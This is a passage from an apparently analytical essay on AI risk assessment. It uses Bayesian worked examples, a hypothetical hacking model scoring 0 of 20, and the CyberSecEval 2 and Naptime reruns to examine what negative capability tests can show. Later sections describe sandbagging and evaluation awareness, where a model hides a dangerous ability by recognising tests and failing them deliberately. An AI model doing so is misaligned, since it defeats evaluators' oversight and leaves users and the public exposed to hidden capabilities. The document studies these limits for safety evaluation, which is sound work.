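On the modal account, the risk from the hacking model depends on how available the outside team's tools were on the day of the first report, which the invented case leaves open. If they were free to download, very little had to change for an attacker to succeed, so the risk was high. If nobody had built them, someone had to invent them first, so the risk was lower. Publishing the weights would raise the risk, and checking every user's identity would lower it. After a result of 0 of 20, many people want to know how close the model came to succeeding, and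 the modal account seems to address roughly that question.

The distance between possible worlds is hard to measure. *Three conceptions of risk* quotes Pritchard's explanation that similarity depends on how much needs to change in the actual world, but change has no obvious unit. For example, it is unclear whether someone inventing a hacking tool is a bigger change than a criminal losing interest in banks and turning to water companies. Hansson also finds it far from clear how to define and determine this distance.

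The account also gives odd results when a developer compares safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks 99 attacks out of 100. It greatly reduces the probability of harm, but the closest world in which an attack gets through may be as close as before. And since no world is closer to the actual world than itself, anything that actually happens counts as having been as risky as possible, even a freak accident. Philosophers still debate whether closeness can replace probability. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2019), in *Varieties of Risk*, started from Pritchard's argument and compared conceptions of risk more widely. Ebert (2026), in a talk of the same name, still argues that the modal conception is ill-suited to the roles a notion of risk has to play. Ranking safeguards is surely one of those roles. Closeness might work better as a supplement to probability, for instance as a warning that a small probability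 depends on a single fragile barrier.

### What the model can do

The ability to hack is more clearly a property of the model than the risk of an attack is. Philosophers would call this ability a disposition, a property that something has because of what it would do in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile even in a padded box, because it would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor. Similarly, a model that solves 0 of 20 tasks may already be able to solve 15, because it would solve them if it had better tools.

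To make this precise, evaluators have to separate the model from its circumstances. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the identity of the system under test from its operational context, which includes its settings, tools and computing budget. They take the distinction from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who identify a language model with its architecture and weights and treat everything else, including prompts, content filters and the method for choosing each next word, as "background conditions".

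They think most AI researchers assume that a model has an ability if it performs the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. This view explains how a model can have an ability that it fails to show, but they consider it too generous. A person may reliably tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries only because he has already seen those vases and memorised the answers. A language model can likewise memorise test answers from its training data.

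So they add a condition. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest changing the input to check whether the output is directed at the task. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if one of the numbers changes, and the same answer if only the wording of the question changes. A model prompted to answer "57" to everything will fail this check, even though 57 is the correct sum.

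By this definition, the developer's 0 of 20 is compatible with the ability to hack, since only one set of background conditions has to work. The outside team's 15 of 20 is good evidence of the ability, but the team should still alter the tasks to check that the model hasn't memorised published solutions, and confirm that the team's tools aren't doing the hacking for it. If the result holds after these checks, the model had the ability on the day of the first report, because the weights are the same. How reliably a model has to succeed depends on the ability, and for some harmful abilities even a single success may be a concern.

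The answer would be less clear if the outside team had fine-tuned the model. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new one, though they accept that fine-tuning that takes little compute gives indirect evidence of what the original could do. They also suggest that the compute required could indicate how difficult the ability is to elicit. Pritchard's account would then have at least a rough measure of distance for one of the things that has to change.

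### Safety outside the model

A capability can be a property of a model even when the risk is not. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it is usually meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

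They limit the argument mostly to misuse and allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for instance, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their case also seems weaker for hacking than for phishing, since an exploit for a water company's control system is less like an ordinary email. But a criminal or the company's own security team could use the same exploit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with the objective reading. They deny that the model alone determines how safe it is, but risk can still be an objective fact about the model and its setting together. A person weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, and both weights are objective even though neither depends on the person alone. Similarly, the hacking model poses a greater risk if anyone can download it and water companies run outdated software than if the developer monitors every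 user and the companies have fixed their systems. The model's capability is the same in both cases, and the difference in risk doesn't depend on what an assessor knows.

The objective risk could therefore have changed during the four months, even though the weights, and so the capability, stayed the same. If the outside team invented and published its tools during that time, attackers gained a new way to use the model and the risk rose. If water companies improved their defences, it may have fallen.

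The risk from releasing a model also depends on what else is available. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing "marginal risk", the additional risk compared with existing models and other technologies. If attackers can already download a model that solves 15 of the 20 tasks, releasing another like it may add little risk. They and several collaborators had found a low marginal risk from open models that automate the search for software vulnerabilities, but they were judging the models and defences of early 2024, and both have changed since.

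A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model. Safety engineers have good reason to agree. Hansson explains that they would rather replace a flammable material than surround it with fire extinguishers, because as long as the material is there, some unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. Similarly, a model that can't hack is safer in this respect than one that can but has safeguards around it. Capability isn't the same as risk, but it has a special place in an assessment because a model without the ability can't cause harm by this route in any setting, while the risk from a model with the ability may be high or low depending on everything else.

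### What would a later test correct?

When the outside team publishes its result, the developer will probably say that its own estimate of 2 in 10,000 was wrong. Realists can ask what the estimate was wrong about. If the risk was only a state of the developer's knowledge, and the developer reasoned well from its evidence, then the estimate was right at the time, and the later test changed what the developer knew without correcting an error.

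A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* appeals to a similar intuition, using the example of a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. Most people would say that the car would be just as safe with the same rod if nobody had written the standard. The commenter adds that using the rod without a standard would still be an unwise decision, even though the car is safe.

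De Finetti could have replied that the realists' argument shows that there are facts behind a risk assessment, but not that the risk itself is one of them. Someone who looks up one of his digits of π learns what the digit is, but that doesn't show that it had a true probability to discover. Similarly, the outside team corrected the developer about what the model can do, which both readings accept is a fact.

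To get further, realists need an example in which people use later evidence to reduce a rate of harm, and airbags are a good one. Hansson recounts that engineers ran laboratory crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, before carmakers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor. Engineers then studied real accidents and improved the airbags, which made these injuries rarer and less severe. People were already being injured at some rate before the engineers started counting, so it would be strange to say that the risk appeared only then.

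The same could happen with common harms from AI, such as fraud, where investigators can count cases. It is much less likely to happen with the developer's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of an attack on a water company, because checking that figure would require a long record of similar models and similar attacks.

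## Can one risk estimate contain both?

In the worked example, the developer put the probability of a damaging attack at about 2 in 10,000 after its clean test. That figure was an average over two possibilities. The developer was about 98% sure that the model couldn't hack, in which case the chance of such an attack was zero, and about 2% sure that it could, in which case the chance was 1 in 100. On the two-level reading, the 1 in 100 is a chance, while the 98% and the 2% are the developer's credences. If the setting didn't change during the four months, someone who says that the danger was there all along is right about the chance, and someone who says that the risk rose is right about the developer's estimate.

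### The probability of a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick added a second level to their definition of risk because, they write, whenever an analyst presents a risk estimate, someone asks how confident the analyst is in it. If the estimate is already a statement of confidence, the person seems to be asking how confident the analyst is in their own confidence, a question Kaplan and Garrick thought had no answer. But they thought the worry behind it was reasonable. A review committee's main criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, concerned the uncertainty of its results.

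Their solution is to imagine taking the same action a great many times and counting how often each scenario occurs, which would give each scenario a frequency. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst doesn't know the frequencies and spreads credence over their possible values. Risk analysts call this the "probability of frequency" approach. Here "frequency" stands in for chance, and "probability" means credence.

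A coin shows what the second level adds. One can ask how probable heads is on the next toss, or what percentage of 10,000 tosses will be heads. The answer to the second question is a distribution, and its mean is the answer to the first, but the distribution can't be recovered from the mean. Someone who has examined a coin carefully and someone holding a bent coin they have never tossed might both say 50% for the next toss. The first expects close to 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, and the second wouldn't be surprised by 2,000 or 8,000. The distribution therefore captures part of what risk analysts call strength of knowledge.

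### Two kinds of uncertainty

The two levels roughly match two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could in principle reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness and remains however much anyone learns. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference with a coin toss. Before the toss, his audience happily says the probability of heads is 50%. He then tosses the coin, looks at it and covers it up. Most people still say 50%, but more grudgingly, because the only uncertainty left comes from their own ignorance.

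Uncertainty about the hacking model can be both aleatory and epistemic. The software that runs the model chooses each word partly at random, so the model may solve a task on some attempts and fail on others. Suppose it succeeds 5% of the time. A developer who knew this figure exactly still couldn't predict whether the next attempt would succeed, and that uncertainty is aleatory. Not knowing whether the figure is 5% or 0.5% is epistemic uncertainty, and running the task a few thousand times would remove most of it.

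For de Finetti, both kinds are degrees of belief. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, defends this view with the example of a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. A person who can't see inside the program can give a probability for the next output without knowing whether it comes from a fixed calculation or a source of random numbers.

### From chances to credences

A two-level estimate needs a rule that connects the levels. The American philosopher David Lewis supplied one. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, called it the Principal Principle because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a simplified version:

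C(*A* | ch(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

Here ch(*A*) is the chance of an event *A*, and C is the credence of a reasonable person at the beginning of an inquiry. If they learn only that the chance of *A* is *x*, they should believe to degree *x* that *A* will happen.

People are seldom certain of a chance, so Lewis also works through an example with three possible values. Someone is 27% sure that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% sure that it is 35%, and 51% sure that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80), or 62%. The developer's figure of 2 in 10,000 is calculated the same way, from two possible values.

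The principle also determines which evidence should matter. If someone is certain that a coin is fair, hearing that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses should leave their credence in heads at 50%. Lewis admits that staying certain after such a record may be unreasonable, but he argues that the record matters only by changing a person's mind about the chance. The exception is what he calls inadmissible evidence, which bears directly on the outcome, such as a report from a reliable witness who saw the coin land. Similarly, a developer who is sure that the chance of an attack this year is 1 in 100 should stop using that figure if a water company calls to report an intruder in its network.

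### The same mathematics without chances

De Finetti didn't believe in chances, but his representation theorem shows that he could do the same calculations without them.

De Finetti's theorem starts from a judgement he called exchangeability. A person treats a series of attempts as exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to the probability they assign it. For example, they consider a success followed by two failures as probable as two failures followed by a success. This judgement is a belief about observable results only. De Finetti proved that anyone who holds such beliefs about a series that could continue forever must assign the same probabilities as someone who treats the attempts as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and spreads credence over the possible biases. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes the beliefs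 as "mixtures of independent coin tossing experiments".

Spiegelhalter concludes that in practice people may not have to decide whether chances exist outside quantum physics, because it is often useful to act as if they do. Costa objects to the phrase "as if", which he thinks revives an old confusion about what de Finetti was denying. They hardly disagree about the mathematics. A subjectivist and a realist can use the same formula, even if the subjectivist treats the unknown bias as a convenient way to organise expectations about future attempts and the realist thinks the bias exists.

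Exchangeability is still a substantial assumption. If the 20 hacking tasks get steadily harder, a success on the last is much more surprising than a success on the first, so the order matters. In that case, neither the subjectivist nor the realist should describe the whole series with one unknown number.

### What 0 out of 20 implies

Let *p* be the chance that the model, using the developer's tools, succeeds on one attempt at a hacking task like these. This isn't the chance of an attack on a water company. Suppose that before the test the developer considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

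If the chance of success is *p*, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. By Bayes' theorem, the developer's credence after the test is spread over the values of *p* in proportion to that quantity:

*f*(*p*) = 21(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>

The factor of 21 makes the total credence add up to one. This is the Beta(1, 21) distribution, whose parameters are one plus the number of successes and one plus the number of failures. Its density is highest at *p* = 0 and falls quickly as *p* grows.

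The average of the distribution is 1/22, so the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 4.5%. The developer can be 95% sure that *p* is below about 13%. The probability of 100 more failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> averaged over the distribution, or 21/121, so the probability of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 1 − 21/121, or about 83%.

Few people who read "0 of 20, low risk" would guess that an attacker who can try 100 times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the assumptions hold. Nor could they calculate that figure from a single estimate of *p*. They would get 99% if the developer reported 4.5% as the exact value, and zero if it reported the observed 0% as exact. The distribution gives a figure between the two because it includes values of *p* so small that even 100 attempts would probably fail.

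It also shows that the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the question. For the next attempt alone, not knowing *p* accounts for only about 4% of the variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, and the rest is aleatory. For the number of successes in the next 100 attempts, not knowing *p* accounts for about 82%. Machine-learning researchers have proposed many competing measures of the two kinds, and some doubt that the distinction is meaningful. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue that the measures follow from earlier choices about the model and how to score its errors, so researchers don't have to define them separately. The hacking test fits that view, since the balance changes with the question while the weights and the evidence stay the same.

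### The assumptions behind the numbers

With only 20 attempts, the prior matters a good deal. The uniform prior implies that before the test the developer gave the first attempt a 50% probability of success, which may be far too high for difficult tasks. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more credence on success rates near 0 and 1. With that prior, the next attempt has a 2.4% probability of success, and the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 59%, compared with 83% under the uniform prior.

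Experience with similar systems can provide a better prior. To estimate how often a turbine will shut down at one power plant, Kaplan and Garrick would build the prior from general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, then update it with the plant's own record. A developer could do the same with earlier models' scores on these tasks. It would have to decide which earlier models were similar enough, and a new model trained to code better than all of them may not belong in the group.

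The most important assumption is that future attempts are exchangeable with the 20 the developer ran. This requires the tasks to represent what attackers will ask the model to do, and elicitation to stay the same. In the invented case, elicitation changed because the outside team brought better tools. Under Beta(1, 21), the probability of solving at least 15 of another 20 tasks is about one in four million. When something that improbable happens, the developer should conclude that attempts with the new tools have a different *p*, rather than that it was unlucky.

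If the developer starts again from a uniform prior, 15 successes in 20 attempts give a Beta(16, 6) distribution for the success rate with the new tools, with a mean of 73%. Pooling all 40 attempts would give a mean of 38%, which is badly wrong for both sets of tools.

### Better knowledge or a safer system

The two levels help separate learning about a danger from reducing it. Suppose the developer runs another 180 attempts under the same conditions, and all of them fail. Alternatively, suppose it runs no more tests but installs a filter that stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed.

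| Situation | Next attempt succeeds | 95% upper bound on the chance | At least one success in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 13% | 83% |
| 0 of 200 | 0.50% | 1.5% | 33% |
| 0 of 20, plus the filter | 0.45% | 1.3% | 32% |

The last two rows are almost the same, but they describe different events. The extra tests did not change the chance, but they gave the developer good reason to think it had always been small. The filter divided the chance by ten, whatever it was, and the developer learned nothing about the model from it. If a developer reported only the 33% or the 32%, readers could not tell which of these it had done.

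The difference also matters for planning. Before running the 180 attempts, the developer should have thought it about 90% likely that at least one would succeed, so it couldn't count on all of them failing. A working filter, however, reduces the chance whatever the tests would have found.

### What the distribution hides

Aven doubts that the second level is always worth the effort. He analysed the liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger with and without it. In the simpler version, an analyst assigns one probability to each step: 0.005 to a gas release, 0.7 to the gas not igniting immediately, and 0.2 to it igniting later. Multiplying them gives a probability of 7 in 10,000 that somebody dies.

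In the two-level version, each of these numbers becomes an unknown chance with a range around it, such as 0.003 to 0.007 for the release. Aven drew 1,000 random combinations from the ranges and found a 44% credence that the chance of at least one death lies between 4 and 7 in 10,000. The average is still about 7 in 10,000. He recommends the simpler version for a one-time decision because he found no decisive benefit from the extra complexity. He thinks the second level can be important when a plant is operating and new data keeps arriving, because it gives analysts a consistent way to update. A developer that keeps testing a model after release is in much the same position as the plant's operator.

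Neither version protects against a wrong model of the situation. The real studies of the plant assumed that if a passing ship struck a gas tanker at the quay, the gas would ignite immediately, so they didn't calculate the risk from a cloud of gas drifting towards the public. A critic of the studies found it very hard to see how such cold, heavy gas could ignite immediately. Wider ranges around the existing numbers wouldn't have revealed the omission.

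The developer could be making a similar mistake with the 20 hacking tasks. Perhaps they all require a program that the AI model can't operate, and real attacks don't. Then the developer has in effect seen one failure instead of 20, and a uniform prior gives a probability of 1/3 that the AI model succeeds at a task without that obstacle. If the developer is 90% confident in its original statistical model after seeing the results and 10% confident in this alternative, it can average the two: (0.9 × 4.5%) + (0.1 × 33.3%), or about 7.4%. Aven accepts this kind of weighting, which he credits to George Apostolakis, but he rejects attempts to quantify a statistical model's remaining inaccuracy. He argues that analysts should improve the model if it isn't good enough, and otherwise present their results as conditional on it.

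That seems right, but analysts can weigh only the alternatives that somebody has thought of. An upper bound of 13% depends on the model of the test being correct, and analysts must add any doubt about whether the whole safety argument is sound.

### Do AI harms have chances at all?

The case for objective chances is strongest for a model's outputs. Spiegelhalter is sceptical of objective probability, but he makes an exception for a few repeatable set-ups whose results are stable in the long run, including dice, roulette wheels and pseudorandom number generators. He calls their probabilities "pseudo-objective" because the underlying process may be deterministic. A language model that picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator plausibly belongs on this list. If the weights, prompt, tools and sampling settings stay fixed, anyone can run the same task 10,000 times and count the successes.

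The *p* in the calculation above is already less secure than that, because it covers a mixture of tasks that were not chosen at random. The model may have a definite success rate on each task, but its rate across "hacking tasks like these" depends on which tasks count, so the reference class problem arises again.

A one-off catastrophe is much harder to fit into this picture. Spiegelhalter excludes risk analysis and catastrophe models from his exception. In his view, people who put a probability on such events are expressing their uncertainty, and there is no true value to estimate. The frequentist Richard von Mises went further and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning when applied to a single person. He would presumably have said the same about the release of a single model.

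Lewis, by contrast, thought that a single event can have a chance. In his view, a coin about to be tossed has a chance of landing heads whether or not any similar coins exist, and science needs both chance and credence. Loewer (2004) notes in *David Lewis’s Humean Theory of Objective Chance* that Lewis designed his framework to represent the chances of single cases, though philosophers still agree on little about what chance is. Lewis's examples are also easier than an attack on a water company. One is a tritium atom, whose chance of decaying within a year comes from a well-tested physical theory, whereas no comparable theory covers the decisions of criminals.

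If a catastrophe has no objective chance, not even a chance of zero, the only probability left to estimate is the developer's credence that it will happen. Suppose a developer says it is 98% sure that the chance of an attack is zero and 2% sure that it is 1 in 100. With no real chance to be uncertain about, the developer is uncertain only about whether the attack will happen, and its credence in that is 2 in 10,000. Dividing its credence between the two chances could still record how much new evidence would change the developer's mind, but it could also lead readers to mistake a guess for a measurement with an error bar.

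A developer doesn't have to treat every step the same way, though. It can give a two-level estimate for quantities it can measure through repeated trials, such as the model's success rate on a task or the filter's failure rate. For the probability that someone attacks a water company, it can state a plain credence and the reasons for it.

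## What does it show when a test finds no dangerous capability?

In the worked example, the developer's probability that its model could hack fell from 30% to about 2% after the model solved 0 of 20 tasks. Most of that fall came from assuming that the developer's tools would reveal the ability 95 times in 100 if the model had it. The tasks couldn't test this assumption. The strength of a negative result depends mainly on this detection rate, which evaluators have few ways to measure.

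### Why successes and failures differ

If a model has an ability whenever some set of background conditions reliably brings it out, evaluators can prove the ability by finding one such set. To prove that the model lacks it, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and fine-tuning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because the model can do at least that much. They argue that failures can't set an upper bound with current methods, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do.

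Solving a task may also prove less than it seems to, because the task may have an easier solution than its designers intended. And the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but not necessarily on the problems real attackers face.

### How far a negative result lowers the probability

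Suppose the developer again starts out 30% sure that attackers could get its model to do serious hacking. This time, its test detects the ability in only 60% of the models that have it, and never gives a false positive. The table compares this test with one that detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it, using 1,000 hypothetical models that match these figures exactly.

| Detection rate | Able models found | Able models missed | Models without the ability | Probability of the ability after a negative result |
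|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 120 | 700 | 120 of 820, or 14.6% |
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 700 | 30 of 730, or 4.1% |

About 15 of every 100 negative reports from the weaker test therefore concern models that can hack, even if every assessor reasoned well and reported honestly. Whether those reports were wrong depends on what the assessors claimed in them.

Outsiders won't catch all of these cases. If a second team rechecked all 820 negative results using an independent test that also had a 60% detection rate, it would overturn 72 of them and miss 48 models that can hack. The share of results overturned, about 9%, would therefore be lower than the share that concern capable models.

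As before, the developer's possible estimates of the probability that the model has the dangerous capability average out to the 30% prior, so a better test doesn't reassure the developer more on average. With the weaker test, the developer has an 82% chance of ending at 14.6% and an 18% chance of ending at 100%. With the stronger test, the developer has a 73% chance of ending at 4.1% and a 27% chance of ending at 100%.

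The prior also matters. After a negative result from the weaker test, a developer with a prior of 5% ends at about 2%, and one with a prior of 60% ends at 37.5%.

Running more tests helps only if they could fail for different reasons. Two independent tests, each with a 60% detection rate, would both miss 48 of the 300 able models, so two negative results would leave a 6.4% probability that a model has the ability. But if the first test missed the ability because the model lacked a debugger, a second test without one would leave the probability at 14.6%. This is why a test by an outside team with its own tools is more informative than a repeat by the same evaluators.

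Even a large number of attempts can also miss a harm that is rare. Suppose a released model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 uses. Evaluators who try it 1,000 times have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers, which is also what they would see if the true rate were zero. Over a million uses, though, the model would give about ten such answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues more generally that, when the number of independent trials is limited, there is a rate of harm below which a result of zero can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Whether the rate in a particular test is that low depends on what the evaluators count as harm. A stricter judge who also counts borderline answers will find a higher rate, which may be high enough to measure.

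### What has to go right

Barnett and Thiergart's claim that failures can't set an upper bound sounds stronger than the arithmetic allows, since a test with a 90% detection rate cuts the probability from 30% to about 4%. They could reply that nobody knows the detection rate. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists assumptions that evaluators need before they can treat a negative result as evidence that a model is safe. The first three below closely match the side-claims in Goemans and colleagues' template. Deliberate underperformance appears in *Declare and Justify* as one way for elicitation to fail, but it needs different remedies, so it is separate here:

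1. The evaluators considered the route by which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that could cause the harm would also succeed at the proxy tasks.
3. The evaluators elicited as much capability as the threat requires.
4. The model did not underperform on purpose.

Multiplying the probabilities that each of these holds, given that the earlier ones do, gives a rough detection rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer sets them at 90%, 85%, 80% and 98%. The detection rate is then only about 60%. Perfect elicitation would raise it to 75%, and a negative result would still leave a 9.7% probability that the model has the ability. To reach a detection rate of 90%, the developer would need all four probabilities to be at least 90%.

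### Routes and proxies

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the first assumption for misuse. The evaluators would have to find every route that malicious people could find, and they would probably need help from experts in each field. This is difficult when the attacker is a government with many specialists. It is even harder when an AI system might cause harm on its own, because the system may notice a route that no human has thought of. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might recognise a biological threat that people had missed.

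The second assumption is that anyone capable of the attack would be able to do the proxy tasks, so that failing them rules the attack out. The tasks don't have to look like a real attack. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests, gives the example of multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. These test information that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that fails them is less likely to be dangerous, but passing them doesn't show whether it is.

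The same card shows that one score can be evidence against one threat and almost no evidence about another. Google used capture-the-flag challenges to judge whether the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. Poor results would rule that out, but the model could still give a human attacker substantial help by speeding up work on the phases of an attack that the challenges leave out. Google therefore added a second set of challenges to cover more of the skills an attacker uses.

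A proxy also fails if there is another way to do the damage. Perhaps the developer's 20 tasks all involve finding a flaw in software, while the easiest way into the water company is to guess an employee's password. The model could then be unable to do any of the tasks and still help with the attack.

### Trying as hard as the attacker

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a claim about what a model can do as a claim about one testing configuration if the elicitation isn't described. It cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on certain agentic tasks, where differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

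For misuse, evaluators only have to match the attackers they stand in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a developer can check this by comparing the labour and skills of its red team, the people who play the attackers, with those of the real attackers. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. If this team can't make the model dangerous, the developer has some reason to think the terrorists can't either.

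The comparison holds for a fixed model in fixed surroundings. No red team can match everything that AI researchers worldwide will invent later. So Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as scaffolding and training methods improve, reasoning that the red team can read the same published research as the attackers. Retesting works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a new test finds a dangerous capability. It works much less well if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall them.

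Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can have advantages over attackers. Evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while the public has only monitored access. But these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights.

On this view, the first report in the invented case may have been valid only for a limited time. If the outside team's tools didn't exist yet, the result of 0 of 20 could have been a reasonable bound on what attackers could do that month, but not on what they could do four months later.

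Companies have started to adopt the principle, but they don't always give enough detail for outsiders to check how they apply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% for how well its elicitation methods match the efforts of potential attackers. The company promised to use fine-tuning, better prompts, useful tools and groups of models working together, with resources based on those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers wanted to know what resources the company assumed the attackers had and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

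Redwood Research and Barnett and Thiergart disagree less than their wording suggests about whether a capability evaluation can set an upper bound. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a test that produces one, and Barnett and Thiergart say this is impossible. But Redwood Research's bound applies to a particular setting and a particular group of attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could assess such misuse in principle, but doubt that they do it well in practice. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing tests missed important threats or drew out too little of what models can do.

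The two sources also agree that an AI system acting on its own is a harder case. No human attacker limits how much of its ability the system can use, so the red team has to bring out close to the system's maximum ability.

### When the model holds back

Sandbagging isn't the only reason a capable model might fail a test. The model may also avoid dangerous tasks because it was trained to avoid harm, or it may imitate how a typical person would attempt a task instead of using a better method of its own.

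Sandbagging usually requires a model to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model is hiding anything, but it weakens the evidence from a test that finds no dangerous capability. Evaluators want to know what the model would do for an attacker, and a model that can tell a test from a real attack may behave differently in each.

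More attempts may not help much if the model infers that it is in a test and settles on one policy for the whole test. All the results then depend on that one choice, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that together they can't carry more information than the choice itself carries. Twenty failed hacking attempts might be 20 pieces of evidence about the model's hacking ability, or they might all reflect one decision not to hack during tests.

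*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model with a dangerous capability can behave exactly like one without it, provided the model can draw every distinction its evaluator draws. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour then can't tell the two models apart. Trying harder to elicit the capability doesn't remove this limit, though an evaluator who draws finer distinctions can. So a safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperated.

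That result concerns what a model could do and gives no probability that any model does it. Redwood Research judged that the models of its time weren't capable enough for targeted sandbagging. Models have since become much more capable, so evaluators can't simply reuse that judgement. In the detection-rate calculation, if a model that could hack had a 10% chance of successfully hiding that ability, the detection rate couldn't exceed 90%, however good the tasks and tools were. A negative result would then leave at least a 4.1% probability that the model could hack.

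To reduce the problem, evaluators can fine-tune the model on examples of the dangerous task, so that training rewards it for doing its best. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws, but not for methods of attack that no human has discovered. Evaluators can also look for suspicious patterns, such as much worse performance on dangerous tasks than on equally difficult harmless ones.

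Redwood Research also discusses a way to measure how well elicitation works. Researchers train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then check whether the usual methods recover it. If the methods succeed on many different such models, evaluators have some evidence of a high detection rate, which most negative results lack. This evidence is still indirect, because a model that learned to underperform by itself may do so in a different way, and researchers can't run the check on an ability they have never seen the model use.

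### Tests that a rerun overturned

Researchers have documented a few cases in which the same model scored much higher after someone changed the test. The clearest case involves a set of cybersecurity tests that Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta introduced in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) and ran on several companies' models. In one part, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. The model saw the program's source code and had to answer with a single input, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and the Meta researchers concluded that language models weren't likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states".

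Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the tests with a system called Naptime. It let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether the answer worked. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow tests:

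| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt, rerun by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is unusually good evidence because of the first row. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo did no better for Glazunov and Brand than it had for Meta, so an improvement in the model can't explain the jump. Repeated attempts explain only a little of it, because all the solutions from the original prompt were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they made.

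Small changes to the prompt also mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Its score rose to as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, an instruction that an attacker would presumably also give.

On a second set of tests, which involved more complex memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Some of this gain was misleading. Glazunov and Brand had added a more reliable way to detect crashes, which doubled the single-attempt score even without Naptime. They then noticed that many of the programs could be crashed easily in a way the designers hadn't intended. After they fixed this, the score with Naptime fell to 0.55, compared with 0.12 for a single attempt with the original prompt. The increase was still large, but the correction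 shows that a rerun can overstate an ability that a first test missed.

The rerun didn't reveal an immediate danger. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. These tests always contain a bug, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. So Meta's practical conclusion about the models of 2024 was probably right, but its score was far too low and wasn't a good reason for that conclusion.

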